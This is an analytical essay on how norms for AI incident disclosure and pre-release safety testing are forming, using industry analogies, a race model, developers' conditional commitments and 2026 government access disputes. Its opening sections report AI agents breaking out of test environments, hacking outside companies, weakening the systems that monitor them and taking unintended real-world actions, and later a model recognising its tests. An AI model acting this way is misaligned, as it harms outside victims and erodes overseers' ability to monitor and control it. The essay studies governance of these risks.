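In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face (Cameron 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). About a week later Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). On 26 August OpenAI released *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a technical report and METR's own account of the incident. The company acknowledged that it had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments (Sabin 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

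According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to the US government. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. A year earlier there was no settled expectation that developers would publish such incidents, so these reports offer an unusual chance to watch a practice form.

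Fear of exposure best explains the beginning. Suppose that owning up harms a company by 2 units and being found out harms it by 8. The company should then own up if it thinks the chance of being found out is above a quarter. Hugging Face was bound to investigate a break-in, and the three companies that Anthropic's models had hacked could have found traces of the hacking in their own records. OpenAI's earlier behaviour was consistent with this reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credited OpenAI as the only company assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy, but noted that it did so only after journalists revealed how restrictive its rules on criticising the company were.

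The dates also point this way. If OpenAI had simply believed in telling the public, it could have described the cases from May and June when they happened. But it couldn't have reported cases it hadn't yet noticed, and its August report suggests it had overlooked a good deal. Staff probably found some of the older cases only because the Hugging Face break-in made them go back and look.

Legal duty explains less of why companies publish detailed accounts of incidents, since reporting laws mostly require them to tell only officials or the people affected. But these disclosures make an incident harder to keep secret, and a company may prefer to publish its own version before another one leaks.

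Neither explanation works well for the October cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring, because nobody outside the company was a victim and only its own staff could have revealed what had happened. Reputation is a more plausible explanation. Once OpenAI had promised to be open about such incidents, a leak about one it had kept quiet would have been far more damaging than the incident itself. The White House was also settling the details of its voluntary tests in the same weeks as the first disclosures, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited to discuss them. OpenAI had just admitted to a break-in, so it had good reason to look like a company that officials could work with.

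People have mostly criticized these reports for being late. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health data portal in June, but the Australian government heard about it only in September, which annoyed the prime minister. Police in Philadelphia complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report a false tip that Claude had sent them. Such complaints encourage companies to report sooner, as long as early reports are criticized less than late ones. But all of these disclosures came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If nobody asks the other developers what their agents have been doing, the two companies that reported the most will appear to have the worst agents, and the others will have little reason to report too.

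### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to protect a shared reputation without waiting for the law, and researchers have had longer to study the results. The chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The main American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s and required members to accept principles and codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Members reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

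In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this worked. They followed more than 3,000 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using a federal database to which plants must report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. This let them see which companies joined and whether members then cleaned up faster than non-members.

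Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, as were those with well-known names. The industry could truthfully advertise that members' emissions fell during the period, but non-members' emissions fell too. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They argued that a company could share in the programme's good reputation without doing much to earn it, because nobody would expel it. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used later data to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

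American nuclear operators did much better, by most accounts. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), using the institute's documents and interviews with people in the industry and its regulator. The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could close all of them.

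INPO sent teams that included experienced staff from other companies to each plant for a couple of weeks at a time. They graded the plant and gave the findings to its chief executive in confidence. At the chief executives' annual meeting, INPO showed them all how each plant had done. Rees found that the embarrassment of a bad grade in front of one's peers was a powerful motive. The industry's mutual insurer also took the grades into account when it set premiums.

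Embarrassment did not always work. INPO had criticised Philadelphia Electric, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting enough of a response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. Rees concluded that peer pressure worked partly because everyone knew the regulator could step in if it failed.

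Rees's evidence is weaker than King and Lenox's in that every operator belonged to INPO, so he had no non-members to compare them with. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the regulator was also tightening its rules and the operators were gaining experience. He could trace in detail how INPO changed what managers did, but he couldn't tell how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

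AI developers resemble chemical companies more than nuclear operators. No one expelled the six Seoul signatories that never published a safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum publishes advice but doesn't grade its members' models in front of their rivals. METR's work inside several companies is closer to an INPO visit, except that no insurer or regulator is known to act on METR's findings.

To some extent, one AI developer's failure can hurt the others, as was true of the nuclear operators, who watched one another for that reason. When the White House called a meeting about its tests in August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to break-ins, it reportedly invited Google as well. But most American electricity companies of the 1980s were local monopolies, so a company in Pennsylvania could tell one in Illinois how it had fixed a faulty valve without losing customers.

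## How competition weakens testing norms

AI developers compete for customers, and one that spends an extra month on testing gives its rivals a month to get ahead. This can weaken a testing norm in three ways. A company may knowingly take less care to move faster. It may announce that how careful it is will depend on how careful its rivals are. Or its standards may slip a little with each launch, without anyone deciding to lower them. A company that knowingly takes less care to keep up might welcome a rule that slowed everyone equally, but one whose standards had slipped gradually might not see why the rule was needed.

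### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that trade safety for speed as they compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is ability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

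A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI first and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the team expects to gain εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

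s = µ / (en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2, so the range of ability is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

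| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race in which teams can gain speed by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, more enmity between teams always raises the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. When everyone's ability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead when e is 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

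### How well the model fits today's developers

Some of the assumptions fit well. There are only a few leading developers, they are close in ability, and precautions slow them down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them, and reports that tighter security had delayed the company's research.

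Developers also know much more about one another than they did in 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were effectively ignorant of their own ability because nobody knew how hard AI would be. They now publish benchmark scores with every launch. If the model is right, the capability results in a system card could also increase the risk, because rivals learn from them how close the race is. But secrecy about progress makes it harder for rivals to trust one another.

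The winner-takes-all assumption fits less well. A company that launches a month late loses some sales but can still release its next model, and it has a reputation to protect. The assumption is more realistic if developers believe AI will soon speed up its own development and could turn a small lead into a permanent one. Enmity also varies between rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which suggests he would mind losing to a Chinese developer more than losing to Google.

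Amodei also argues that taking care can help a company compete. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and rivals copy them to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the model, this would mean that some precautions raise a team's score. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to take less care. His argument works best for practices that job candidates can easily see, such as having a safety framework. Candidates probably won't notice how many days a company gave its evaluators.

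### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers' safety frameworks include provisions about competition. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The framework containing this clause was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August OpenAI said it would revise the framework to strengthen safeguards during training.

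Google DeepMind had made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in seven of the twelve frameworks published by March 2025. Anthropic's February 2026 revision separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The version quoted here took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026)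 still listed it as current on 2 December.

Some promises in Anthropic's policy depend on what competitors do. These mainly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
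- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of safety and delay as long as it needs to.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first promise to delay resembles the leader's choice in the race model, where a bigger lead allows more safety. But neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in the model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases its promises don't cover.

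OpenAI's clause lets it lower its standard if a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic guarantees less at the outset and promises more if it is well ahead or its rivals behave well.

### An escape route or an honest limit?

Critics see these clauses as a way out. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the commitments Anthropic had abandoned included a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The company that wants to get out of its promise also judges whether its rivals have been careless. If every developer has such a clause, one careless company could give all the others an excuse. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the careless company limits the damage only a little, since a company can lower its safeguards a long way and still be better than the worst.

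The defence of weaker commitments is that one company can't do much by itself. If one model refuses to help someone with a cyberattack, they can try another. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. A limited promise that a company will keep is also more useful to outsiders than an absolute one it will drop under pressure.

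The defence that rivals are less careful is strongest for misuse, because a criminal can switch to a rival's model. It is weaker for risks inside the company, because a second uncontrolled model makes matters worse even if a rival has already lost control of its own. It is weaker still for testing. If Google gives its evaluators a week instead of a month, OpenAI faces a greater competitive disadvantage from a month of outside testing, but it learns just as much about its own model.

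It matters whether companies use the clauses openly. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under its clause. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose, its own rules require it to publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the trust that helps choose its directors must both approve the report. This is better than a private decision, although none of the people who must approve the report work for a rival or a regulator.

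### Drift at NASA and Boeing

A company can also lower its standards without using any clause. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It describes how people come to accept a breach of a safety standard as normal because they have got away with it so far.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face the same danger as NASA, Boeing and the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At NASA, engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets for years, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. The evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers from the company that built the boosters warned that the cold might make the seals fail. By then, people who wanted to stop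 a launch had to prove it was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

Boeing was under pressure from a new Airbus model and chose to modify its old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The modified plane, the 737 MAX, included software that pushed the nose down in rare conditions. Boeing gradually gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was judged acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data triggered the software.

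Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, where companies treat a launch without a disaster as evidence that their tests work. These companies also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety rules, much as Boeing did.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their paper offers an analogy, and they call its main contribution conceptual rather than empirical. The three famous disasters they chose can show how drift works, but not how often organisations drift and then correct themselves. They also accept that resignations by safety researchers and looser policies might be signs of companies learning from experience. They add that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were.

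They propose to tell learning from drift by checking whether companies change their policies after new findings about safety, which would suggest learning, or after competitive events such as a rival's launch, which would suggest drift. Zhu's finding that three-quarters of important changes to safety frameworks weakened a commitment shows the direction of the changes but not what prompted them. Even with that information, the test could not separate drift from a race, because a company that was knowingly cutting corners to keep up would also loosen its policy after a rival's launch. Someone would also need to know whether the staff realised they were accepting more risk.

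### OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and money it spent on safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days with the new o3 model, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said (quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

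Critics complained about the quality of OpenAI's testing as well as the time allowed for it. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, which might reveal, for example, how much help a model could give with a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. Critics also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints rather than the finished product. A former member of its technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, called it "bad practice" to test one version and release another.

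OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. It pointed out that no standard required the special training, and said it followed best practices and documented them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change because it sets the six months of GPT-4's whole testing programme against the days that some individual testers had with o3. METR had two to three weeks with o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI's reply didn't deny that tests had become shorter, and published accounts of the reply contain no figures showing that automation had made up the difference.

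Of the three explanations, a race fits best, because the sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with named rivals. But the sources were anonymous and may not have known why managers set the dates. The conditional clause doesn't explain the shorter tests, because OpenAI published it four days after the story appeared and didn't justify the tests by pointing to anyone else's poor safeguards. Drift might explain why OpenAI regarded a few days as a good balance. It is a less convincing explanation for the testing of checkpoints, because ARC had also tested early versions of GPT-4 in 2023, so there was no higher standard to drift from.

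### Longer tests and withheld models

Access periods for pre-release testing had been shrinking by April 2025, but METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release that August. Later access periods were shorter again. Competitive pressure to launch quickly may therefore vary from model to model.

Developers have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, off general release because of its hacking ability. Only selected organisations got access, which gave defenders a chance to find and repair flaws first. A company that cared only about speed would have put its most capable model on general sale. The decision may have hurt Anthropic's business less than it seems, since the company could still sell its other models and withholding one as too dangerous publicised its capability. Anthropic's later decision to keep Mythos 5 for selected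 organisations is harder to interpret, because it followed a US government review.

In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, OpenAI slowed its own work. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Even so, Apollo, an outside evaluator, had had only three days with the model when OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

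In its latest delay, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei said that this wasn't a response to any specific incident, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company's shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. The delay is longer than the four weeks METR had with GPT-5, which makes it harder for a leading developer to claim that it couldn't spare a month for outside testing. Delaying a finished model would cost more than delaying training, however, because customers are already waiting for it.

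### Whether automation can save the time

OpenAI's claim that automation makes testing faster has become more plausible since 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks of the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. Anthropic evaluated its own system, but it used real attackers on the same kind of safeguard as the comparison.

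Jailbreak testing is well suited to automation because a program can try thousands of attacks and easily check which ones succeed. Other parts of testing are harder to speed up. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 days, with 12 to run the tests and 8 to design them and interpret the results. If automation makes running the tests ten times faster, the evaluation still takes 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 days. To finish in three days, the evaluator would have to cut design and interpretation from eight days to less than two.

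AI can also help design tests, which may cut eight days to four. But design, the difficult part, is getting harder as models improve. Running the same tests faster would not have helped Apollo with GPT-6 Astra, because the model often recognised them. A model that can work on a task for days also needs tests that last for days, unless someone can speed up the task itself.

Automation can therefore justify a shorter test when the evaluator already has good tests and mainly needs to run them again, such as for a minor update. For a new kind of model, the time it saves would be better spent designing new tests. Developers could support the case for shorter tests by publishing what the longer tests found that the shorter ones missed. If a three-day automated test of an older model found everything that several weeks of human work had found, outsiders would have a reason to accept three days for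 a similar model.

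## How government requests and threats change voluntary access

A developer that refuses to give an evaluator two more weeks because its rivals are close behind may still wait that long if the White House asks. In 2026 the US government asked companies to submit models for early review, to limit who could use a new model, and to keep models from British testers. No statute required companies to agree, but in June the government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so other developers knew what it could do to them.

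"Voluntary" can mean that no law requires something, or that a company can refuse it without serious consequences. British testing in 2024 was voluntary in both senses, since Meta refused it and faced little more than criticism. When a government controls a company's exports and buys its products, complying with its requests may be voluntary only in the first sense.

It is also unclear whether such a request creates an informal rule. White House requests come from officials, which counts against calling them informal rules under Helmke and Levitsky's definition, but they have no published text, and any punishment would have to rely on a law about something else. They also don't fit Bicchieri's account of a social norm very well. If OpenAI holds back a model only because it fears the Commerce Department, it would do so even if its rivals didn't and nobody else minded a refusal. It would probably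 stop once it no longer had anything to fear.

### From testing agreements to an executive order

The first American agreements required little of the companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

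On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

The companies may have wanted these tests, but they also had reason to fear stricter requirements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that CAISI announced the agreements a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) added that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" two months earlier, effectively blacklisting it. By May, the White House was working on guidance that would let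 agencies get around that label and use Anthropic's new models.

Officials argued for weeks about how strict and how mandatory the new testing should be. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, telling reporters he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China (PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony.

That version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

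- Developers could ask the government whether a model under development was covered.
- They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- They could work with the government to choose the partners that would get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, who themselves get the model before the public. The government could therefore have a model for considerably more than 30 days before public release, and anyone else who wants early access has to wait longer than the government does. Many news reports incorrectly described the 30 days as a period before public release.

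The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use the order to require a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), another firm, Taft, advised clients that taking part "may become an industry norm".

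### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the government used one of those other powers. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and foreign nationals living in the United States. It disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of export controls of this kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

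The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and argued that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. This is the account of a company whose two models officials were taking off the market, and the government may have had stronger evidence that it didn't share with Anthropic.

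Cooperating with government testing did not protect Anthropic from the directive. Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had tested its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, after weeks of negotiation and work on the models' security. Only selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

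### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved customers

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying the public release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. It would first release the model to a small group of customers that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

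OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In a blog post quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, it said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", but believed that agreeing was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Its executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but couldn't explain how officials made their choices. They also said the voluntary framework promised in the executive order didn't exist yet.

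There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials had intervened because of what GPT-5.6 could do. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Mythos (Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Anthropic had chosen to limit its first Mythos model in April, so OpenAI might have accepted some restriction without any pressure. But OpenAI's explanation suggests it expected that refusing would delay the wider release longer. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

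In mid-July CNBC reported that the government would now decide which organisations got early access to the most powerful models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. CNBC cited two unnamed people, according to a repost of its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approved releases, saying in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

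The official's statement and CNBC's report could both be accurate. If a company sends in a list, waits for comments and removes the names officials dislike, the government has shaped the release without formally approving anything. A source also told Axios that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, which is harder to reconcile with the official's statement.

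### The unpublished testing framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The executive order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. The official argued that the government didn't have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

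On 4 August the administration went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. What the public knows about its contents comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either.
- During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it.
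- Officials from across the administration would carry out the review, rather than a single agency.
- The government would prefer versions close to release over early ones.

By the time of the September report from CBS News, the White House had still not published the text.

Excluding open models lets a developer avoid the review by releasing a model's weights. An AFP report, carried by TechCentral.ie as *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), suggested that the exemption was meant to help America compete with China. The exemption also matches what the government can control, since officials can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic had to do in June, but can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Covering open models would also have had little effect on Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 matched or beat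 Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark in July.

When officials ask for versions close to release, they test nearly the same model that customers will use, but this does little to address the risks of internal use.

The secrecy also makes it harder for a norm to develop around the framework. Companies that attended the meeting can expect certain things of one another, but those that weren't invited don't know what is expected of them. Even the partners seem to have been unsure of the rules, judging by The Information's article on the early-access programme for selected companies, *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

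### Mythos 5.1 and Britain's access

AISI had depended on American companies' willingness to share their models since the prime minister's announcements in 2023, and from September 2026 it also depended on the White House.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times called this the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Politico's 2024 reporting on Claude 3, if accurate, contradicts that claim, though this may have been the first such case since early access became routine. The Financial Times also reported that comparable American organisations had received the model, and that British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism among American AI companies.

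Anthropic didn't explain why it had left AISI out. Its announcement said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The British government avoided criticising the company. A spokesperson said AISI still worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lacked access to Mythos 5.1. After months of talks, it had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5.

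On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give their new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the offices that had reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

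The administration said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The concern is reasonable for a model that can find flaws in computer networks, since a leak before the flaws were fixed would help attackers. The official also gave Politico a blunter reason: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

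If that was the policy, it hadn't stopped AISI from testing Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra before release, possibly because American officials finished early enough to leave AISI time. But giving one government access first can shut out another even without a ban. If a company plans to launch in 30 days and the American review takes all 30, AISI gets the model on launch day. AISI would have its usual week before launch only if the review finished early or the company postponed the launch.

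*White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Less is known about what OpenAI did with Sol and Luna. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company is on record as protesting, although OpenAI had readily criticised the restrictions on GPT-5.6. Making a foreign evaluator wait costs a company little immediate revenue, unlike delaying a launch.

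Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the missing Mythos test a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such cases because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than the next two years "unserious".

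On 11 October, 40 days after Mythos 5.1 was released, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

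AISI's report of 1 December is the best evidence so far that access resumed. It covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out five weeks after the reversal. AISI tested both with their safeguards off, so OpenAI must have given it special access. But the report's date doesn't show whether AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. Tests of OpenAI's models also aren't evidence that Anthropic, whose missing model began the dispute, has started sharing again.

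### Which parts of the British dispute are on record

The main events are fairly well established, but the link between them is not.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release | The Financial Times reported it, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access |
| Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations | Anthropic's own announcement |
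| The White House asked both companies to put American tests first | Politico's two unnamed sources, and an unnamed British official who confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, asserts it, but Anthropic has given no reason |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph reported it, and Narayan confirmed on record that AISI would keep its access |
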